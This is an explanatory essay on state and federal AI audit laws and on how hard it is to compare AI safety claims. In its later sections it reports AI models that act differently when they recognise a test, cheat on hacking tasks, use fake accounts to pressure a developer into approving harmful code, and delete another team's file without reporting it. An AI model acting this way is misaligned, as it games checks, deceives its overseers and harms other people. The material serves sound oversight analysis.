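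NetChoice is right that AI auditors lack specific procedures. An accountant who audits inventory must attend the count, but no standard sets out how an auditor should check that a developer's dangerous-capability tests were hard enough. NetChoice goes too far in claiming that there is nothing to follow, because auditors could use the general standard ISAE 3000, as the large firms did for online platforms. But the audits of YouTube and TikTok showed how differently two firms can work under it.

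In 1941, the SEC required auditors to state that they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants likewise had no document with that title at the time, and they did not approve one until 1948.

Waiting, as NetChoice preferred, would give companies little reason to develop such standards. But New York City's bias audits were uneven, so the NYU center may be too confident that the mandate will produce good standards. Non-binding guidance would help in Illinois, particularly on how much testing is enough and what counts as a material deviation. The agency could publish some before the first audits begin.

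The politics were unusual because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while NetChoice and two other technology groups opposed it. The two companies' support is some evidence that the audits are feasible, since both would have to undergo them, but weaker evidence that the audits are demanding. Large developers can also bear the cost more easily than a rival that has just passed $500 million in revenue. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiation that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU center.

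### Private regulators and the first SB 813

California focused instead on who should be allowed to assess AI. Its SB 813 began as a version of regulatory markets, an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed for AI. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one, which gives regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods. It also gives them a reason to be lenient, so the scheme depends on the government revoking the licences of lenient regulators.

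Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, proposed a voluntary form of private governance. Developers that met the standards of an approved private body would receive protection from some lawsuits. Companies would take part to gain this protection, whereas Hadfield and Clark's proposal would require them to take part.

SB 813 was at first close to Ball's version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyses the March 2025 draft, under which the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence to a claim unless the misconduct was intentional.

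The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Staff argued that certified companies would have little reason to keep looking for dangers and might prefer not to know. Certifiers competing for customers would also be tempted to lower their standards, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their approval. By contrast, the Securities Act of 1933 let investors sue an auditor over false accounts.

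Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that AI changes too fast for an ordinary government agency and that independent experts could revise their standards faster. This is a good argument for private standards but not for letting certification remove the right to sue. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people who bring such lawsuits, pointed out that a company could already use compliance with good standards to show in court that it had been careful.

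Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify. The attorney general would have had to approve at least one applicant and could not have changed the applicant's plan. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry.

### What became of the liability protection

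In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a "rebuttable presumption". A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care until it saw admissible evidence to the contrary. By June 2026 the bill no longer contained this presumption, and in July the Assembly committee's amendments added a much weaker provision that became law.

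| Version | Effect if a certified or audited system injures someone |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but the injured person can present contrary evidence |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The court may consider the audit, but it does not settle the case |

Under the enacted version, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The pedestrian's family could sue, and the developer could cite its audit in court. The family could presumably cite the same audit if the developer had ignored warnings in it.

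This probably changes little, because courts could already consider such evidence. But it gives developers a small reason to get audited without taking away their reasons to be careful. A thorough audit will also help a developer more in court, since the other side's lawyers will look for gaps.

### The standards commission that disappeared

As the legal protection shrank, amendments added a public standard setter to the bill. The January 2026 version, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. By June, the commission was to have seven members and write both minimum standards, which would define compliance with state law, and advanced standards, which would identify systems that went well beyond that minimum. Auditors with the expertise to apply the advanced standards would become independent verification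 organizations (IVOs).

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked this division of work because a commission could update its standards without a new law. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or, in effect, binding. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that other states, including Ohio and Connecticut, were writing their own versions and that developers might face incompatible definitions of best practice.

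The Chamber had a point about expertise, although FASB was no larger in 2003 and drew on outside specialists. But according to Citizen Portal's report on a hearing, the Chamber had called AB 1405, the companion bill on registering auditors, "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards. It then opposed SB 813, which proposed a body to write such standards, unless the legislature amended the bill. The two objections are consistent only if established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write the standards instead, as TechNet recommended in 2025. Europe's experience with the AI Act suggests that this could take years.

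Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission and gives a smaller job to the state's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs, an application process, and procedures for suspending IVOs that mislead the agency, lose their independence or do poor work.

The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates if the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

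Where practicable, the agency must align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards and accept reports that companies have already obtained for similar purposes. A developer might therefore be able to use a thorough Illinois audit in California. An auditor with a California designation could also cite it in Illinois as evidence of the competence SB 315 requires.

The law does much less to make audits comparable. The commission would have written common standards for AI systems, whereas the agency writes criteria for the organisations that assess them. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. If two IVOs measure the risk of a cyberattack differently, their reports on two developers will be hard to compare. The law would still improve on Illinois's in one respect, because developers that hired the same IVO would face the same test, which they would not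 have written themselves.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the framework as voluntary but also said the law was "establishing independent, third-party evaluations". The second description is an overstatement, because the state could designate IVOs that no developer uses. Demand for IVOs will have to come from customers, insurers, lawyers preparing for lawsuits, or other laws.

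### A register of AI auditors

Newsom signed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 on the same day. She and Sen. Jerry McNerney had agreed to make the two measures work together, as McNerney's office announced in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must pay a fee, list their qualifications and describe their procedures and the standards they use. They do not have to pass an examination, so registration does not show that an auditor is competent.

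The conduct rules are stricter. Auditors may not examine their own work, as Andersen did at Enron. They may not look for a job with the audited company during the audit, and anyone who worked there on the matter under audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after finishing, but the final law dropped this, so they can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

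AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which avoids the wording that caused trouble in Illinois. This better reflects the present state of the field, though it requires little of an auditor where no standard exists. The auditor must also describe the limits of the audit, including any evidence or access it could not get, and keep the documents that support its results for ten years. Readers would at least learn if a developer had refused access to a model, and investigators could later check the work.

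Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following the AICPA's code and its standards for this kind of work. The law gives legal effect to a private profession's standards, as regulators did with financial audits. This arrangement saves accounting firms from following two sets of rules, but it may favour them over technical groups that understand frontier models better.

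Nobody will routinely inspect the auditors. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can then investigate, remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints about accountants go to the state's accountancy board. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, with poor results. Outsiders are even less likely to notice a bad audit of a confidential system. The best source of complaints will probably be the auditor's own staff, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation.

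It is also unclear how many audits the register will cover. In July 2026 the Assembly committee noted that California had not yet enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit, despite several attempts. An earlier draft of the 2025 law on frontier developers contained one. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could carry out audits and how. If that is right, SB 813 and AB 1405 remove part of the obstacle and a mandate may follow. But companies may also have opposed the audits themselves, in which case they will raise other objections.

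### Virginia and Congress

According to VPAP (2026), which tracks Virginia politics, Virginia's HB 797 as introduced would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence to work as an IVO. An advisory board would have helped the agency license and audit IVOs. The legislature instead asked its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to report on IVOs.

The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* required the commission to examine how other states assess AI and what an IVO system would cost. If the commission recommended such a system, it also had to consider whether licensing was feasible and which agency could run it. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

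The article compares IVOs with the big accounting firms and cites Andersen's collapse as proof that auditors stake their reputations on their work. Since the risk to Andersen's reputation did not protect Enron's investors, the example is a better argument for licensing and inspection than for relying on reputation.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. As the Assembly committee describes it, a federal centre would also have licensed IVOs, set their standards of practice, reviewed their findings and suspended those that broke the rules. Large developers would have had to hire an IVO twice a year.

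| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, twice a year |
| What does the auditor judge? | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Risk (IVOs) or controls needed to comply with state law (covered audits) | Compliance with the Act and whether the framework is adequate |
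| Who approves auditors? | Nobody | The state designates IVOs and registers those doing covered audits | A federal centre licenses them |
| Who checks their work? | Nobody routinely | The state, mainly after complaints | The centre reviews their findings |

The federal draft came closest to the system for financial audits because it would have made a public body responsible for setting auditors' standards and disciplining them. It would also have let auditors criticise a weak framework, so developer B could not have passed by promising little. But auditors would have needed some basis for deciding whether a framework was adequate, and the centre's technical standards were to be voluntary.

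In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was drawn from the earlier draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It includes independent audits, and its requirements vary with the size of the developer. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

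Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. The newsletter Transformer reported that month that a revised version would set no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws. Transformer also described two rival proposals that rely more on officials. One would require government approval before an advanced model's release, and the other would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

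Illinois has prepared for a federal law. A developer will be able to comply with SB 315 by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. The state may designate federal rules only if they require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315. If Congress passes a weaker audit requirement and leaves state laws in force, developers will still need the Illinois audit.

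## Whether AI safety claims can be measured and compared

Even if a law requires audits and gives auditors access to the evidence, two developers' audits are comparable only if the developers' safety claims mean the same thing. There is a serious argument that safety claims from different developers will never have the same meaning.

Company accounts use a single unit, money, so an investor can add up a company's pumps, buildings and debts and compare the total with another company's. The accounts also come from a closed system of records. The pump company bought 20,000 pumps and sold 10,000, so it should have 10,000 left, and every purchase should also appear as a payment or as a debt to a supplier. If somebody leaves out a purchase, the records no longer agree, and the auditor can investigate.

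AI safety claims have no common unit, so nobody can add a model's tendency to explain how to make a weapon to the chance that someone steals the model. There is also no complete list of what people might ask a model to do, so if a developer never thought of a test, its files won't show that the test is missing.

Some of the most important safety claims include no numbers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. This is useful, but readers can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or whether another developer would call the same risk "moderate".

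A shared currency alone does not make companies' accounts comparable. Daimler-Benz reported both a profit and a loss for the same year, in the same currency, because it used two sets of accounting rules. Its figures could be compared with those of American companies only under common rules about what to count. AI developers could also agree on some such rules for measuring safety.

### One model, two failure rates

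Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer, such as instructions for making a poison, on 2% of independent attempts. The chance that it does so at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

One tester could report a failure rate of 2% and another a rate of 64%, and both would be honest.

Readers can't always work out from a model's average answer rate how many forbidden questions it will answer after repeated attempts. Suppose testers ask 100 forbidden questions 50 times each. A model that answers each question on 2% of attempts will answer about 64 of them at least once. A model that always answers two of the questions and never answers the other 98 has the same 2% average, but repeated attempts produce answers to only those two. The first model is dangerous because a patient user can get answers to most of the questions, while the second has two specific faults that its developer can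 fix.

A report of "no failures" can also mislead, because a small test may miss infrequent failures. A model that fails on 2% of attempts has about a 5% chance of completing 150 attempts without a failure.

Real results vary just as much depending on what the tester counts as a pass. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Without those passes, the average fell to 26.1%. A buyer needs the lower figure to judge how well a model can hack and the difference between the two to judge whether it follows rules.

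The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessments difficult to compare. A reporting standard would have to settle at least these points:

| What to fix | Two honest ways to report it |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 2% in one attempt, or 64% in 50 |
| What counts as success | All passes, or only those without cheating |
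| Who attacks the model | A script with a fixed list of questions, or an expert trying new tricks for a week |
| Version under test | The bare model, or the product with its safety filters |
| Size of the test | "No failures", or "no failures in 150 attempts" |

Most of these decisions are dull, and a competent committee could make them quickly. Almost any consistent choice would be better than none. Choosing the test questions is harder, because developers can train their models on the answers if the questions are public, and outsiders can't judge the quality of the questions if they are secret.

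### 33 qualities and few standards

Researchers have not yet agreed on what an AI audit should examine. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews work on auditing whole systems, meaning a model together with the software, data and people around it. Its motivating example is the Boeing 737 MAX 8. One crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not learned how to counter its errors. A test of one component might have missed both problems.

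Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. These contained more than 28 approaches to auditing, aimed at 33 qualities such as accuracy, transparency and fairness. The average document covered seven qualities, and one listed 18. More than half did not define the auditor's role, and 65.5% proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. They concluded that most of this work was closer to evaluation than to auditing.

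Some of this variety is harmless, since a surgical robot and a hiring tool need different tests, but some would mislead a buyer. One study of software for detecting skin cancer was presented as an audit of the systems but measured only the models' performance. A hospital also needs to know whether the software improves its doctors' decisions. The review covers mostly academic papers and leaves out ISO's standards, so it provides little evidence about how accounting firms or METR work.

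### Grading an auditor's independence

Readers also need to know how far to trust whoever produced a number. The Assurance Levels describe how deep an audit of a frontier developer goes. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the audit's independence separately. They use one scale for who controls and pays the auditor, and two for problems that are worse in AI than in accounting.

| Grade | Technology shared by the auditor's AI and the system under audit | Evidence |
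|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A different version, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A different vendor's model and tools | Signed logs that an outsider has witnessed, so later changes show |
| 3 | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from secure hardware, which also guards against faking them at the start |

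An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An auditor appointed and paid by a regulator still gets zero if it uses the developer's model to read the developer's summary. If the developer won't disclose what technology the two sides share, the technology grade cannot exceed one.

METR's inquiry at OpenAI would probably be rated no higher than one overall, because it relied on OpenAI's logs and used a model from the same family as the agents under investigation. A reader who knew only that an independent non-profit had done the work might have expected a higher rating.

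Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what the grades might mean in practice. In their model, an internal audit team that checks an agent with a second agent from the same family, using the provider's logs, catches and reports 5.9% of the faults it could detect. An outside firm with different technology and secure records reports at least 77%. These figures depend on assumptions about how often related models miss the same faults and how often auditors report what they find, so they support using different technology but don't predict how actual audits would perform.

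An audit with one weak point can get the same overall grade of zero as one that is weak throughout. Publishing all three grades solves this. A high grade also doesn't show whether the auditor asked the right questions or saw all the records. To address gaps in the records, Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to state what each important record covers and leaves out. That would give AI audits a small part of what a closed set of accounts provides.

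### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the inventory counted in a financial audit, AI models may behave differently when they are being audited. They are also becoming harder to watch. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported from its tests of unreleased models that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system were weakening.

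Anthropic examines a model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised a test, and counts the cases in which that awareness appears to have shaped a choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, this was 43% of the transcripts from automated behaviour tests for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The count leaves out cases in which the signs of awareness were weak or unconnected to anything the model did, so the model may have recognised tests more often than that. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

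The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 10% of other cases. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the auditor will measure

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%,

while users whose requests look nothing like a test will see a rate of 10%. An auditor could look separately at the cases the model did not recognise, but 1,000 tests would contain only 100 of them, and only about ten of those would show misbehaviour.

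Better test results are hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a British institute's test in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree over whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. If the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, the test no longer works and its results don't show that the models are safer for users.

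A model's behaviour also depends partly on who appears to be asking. The non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they seemed to be talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Evaluators who test a developer's models from inside the company might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

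Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, recommends sampling what a model does in ordinary use, without cues that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples can't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right. Auditors could use these samples to check whether their test results are realistic, and use tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared.

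### Conclusions that expire

An audit of a model can be out of date by the time it is published. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using ordinary access and some information from Anthropic. The summary appeared on 9 November, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it. By then METR had published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment instead.

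Developers also release new versions quickly. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 only ten weeks before METR's summary on Mythos 5.2. At that pace, a developer would release about five versions between annual audits, and results for an old version may be a poor guide to a new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

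A fixed expiry date would help only a little, because a developer can connect a model to a new tool at any time. The auditor would help readers more by naming the exact model version and listing the changes that would invalidate the conclusion, such as further training, weaker filters or wider use inside the company. Somebody would then have to tell readers when such a change occurred, but the developer, who would know first, would have little reason to do so.

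### Auditing an estimate

Defenders of AI auditing can point out that financial auditors already deal with very uncertain numbers. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to small businesses and expects to lose 3% of it. The auditor can't count a loss that hasn't happened, but can examine the bank's method, try other assumptions and compare last year's forecast with what borrowers repaid. Auditors also give opinions on accounts that include goodwill from buying another business, which is even harder to assess because its value depends on profits many years away.

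Comparing a developer's predictions with later results works well for failures that happen often. If a developer predicts that its agent will cheat on 2% of a customer's tasks, the customer can find out within a month whether the prediction was right.

A track record is a poor way to check claims about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%. The chance of going ten years without a disaster would be about 99% if the developer were right, but it is still about 90% at the true figure. Ten years without a disaster would therefore hardly help an auditor tell which figure is correct, and the auditor would have to judge the developer's reasoning without a track record to check it against.

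Even a measurable claim may not be worth auditing. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Auditors who checked only estimates backed by good data would risk overlooking the most consequential harms, because the least data exists on the worst outcomes.

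### Auditing the developer's controls

Auditors can avoid some of the measurement problem by checking what the developer did. They can ask whether it ran the 20 tests it promised, who can copy the model and whether anyone approved that list of people, and whether an employee looked at a monitor's alarm on the day it was raised. These questions have fairly definite answers that do not depend on whether a model recognised a test. The answers also stay valid longer than a test score, since a company usually changes its procedures less often than its models.

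*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype for assessing AI systems. The assessors record who is responsible for what at each stage, interview those people about whether they did their part, and score the maturity of the process. They also score the quality of the results, which is sensible because a careful process can still produce a bad system.

Testing controls is the part of AI auditing most ready to use, and accountants have long experience of it. But such tests make two developers comparable only if both must have the same controls, and they need not where each developer writes its own safety framework. Testing controls also risks the third failure on CDT's list. After its model had hurt someone, a developer could show a court or a customer a clean report on its procedures, even though the auditor had never examined whether those procedures worked.

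### Giving every model the same test

The most direct answer to the objection is to run identical tests on every developer's models. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing results from such tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 sets of tests and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

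The tracker resolves the problem of 2% and 64% by stating its unit. For chemical and biological weapons, the score is the chance that an attack gets past the model's safeguards in one attempt. On chemical weapons, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4%. An attacker who kept trying would have a better chance than either score suggests. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once about 69% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 25% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The ranking would stay the same, but GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards might seem less reassuring to a reader.

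*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tested agents for cheating in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, running each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Minor flaws in the method are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The choice of scenarios could explain a gap between 4% and 5%, however, because each score is an average over the 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose.

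In September, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still relied entirely on tests by developers or by assessors they had selected. This was an overstatement even then, because anyone could test the open Chinese models, and Gray Swan's tracker now makes the claim less true of closed models too.

Common tests therefore answer the objection well for the behaviour of released models. They do not cover a model that only a developer's staff can use, or how well the developer protects it from theft. A model's score also does not show whether hiring software built on it treats women fairly, so relying on scores alone could miss some of the harms that affect people most.

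Publishing a bad score also does not oblige anyone to improve it. CDT cites New York's hiring law as an audit requirement that was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, who co-wrote CDT's analysis and used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe. A company can avoid a coding agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs, but people whom a chemical weapon might hurt can't protect themselves by choosing a different model. A bad score protects them only if a regulator, an insurer or the developer acts on it.
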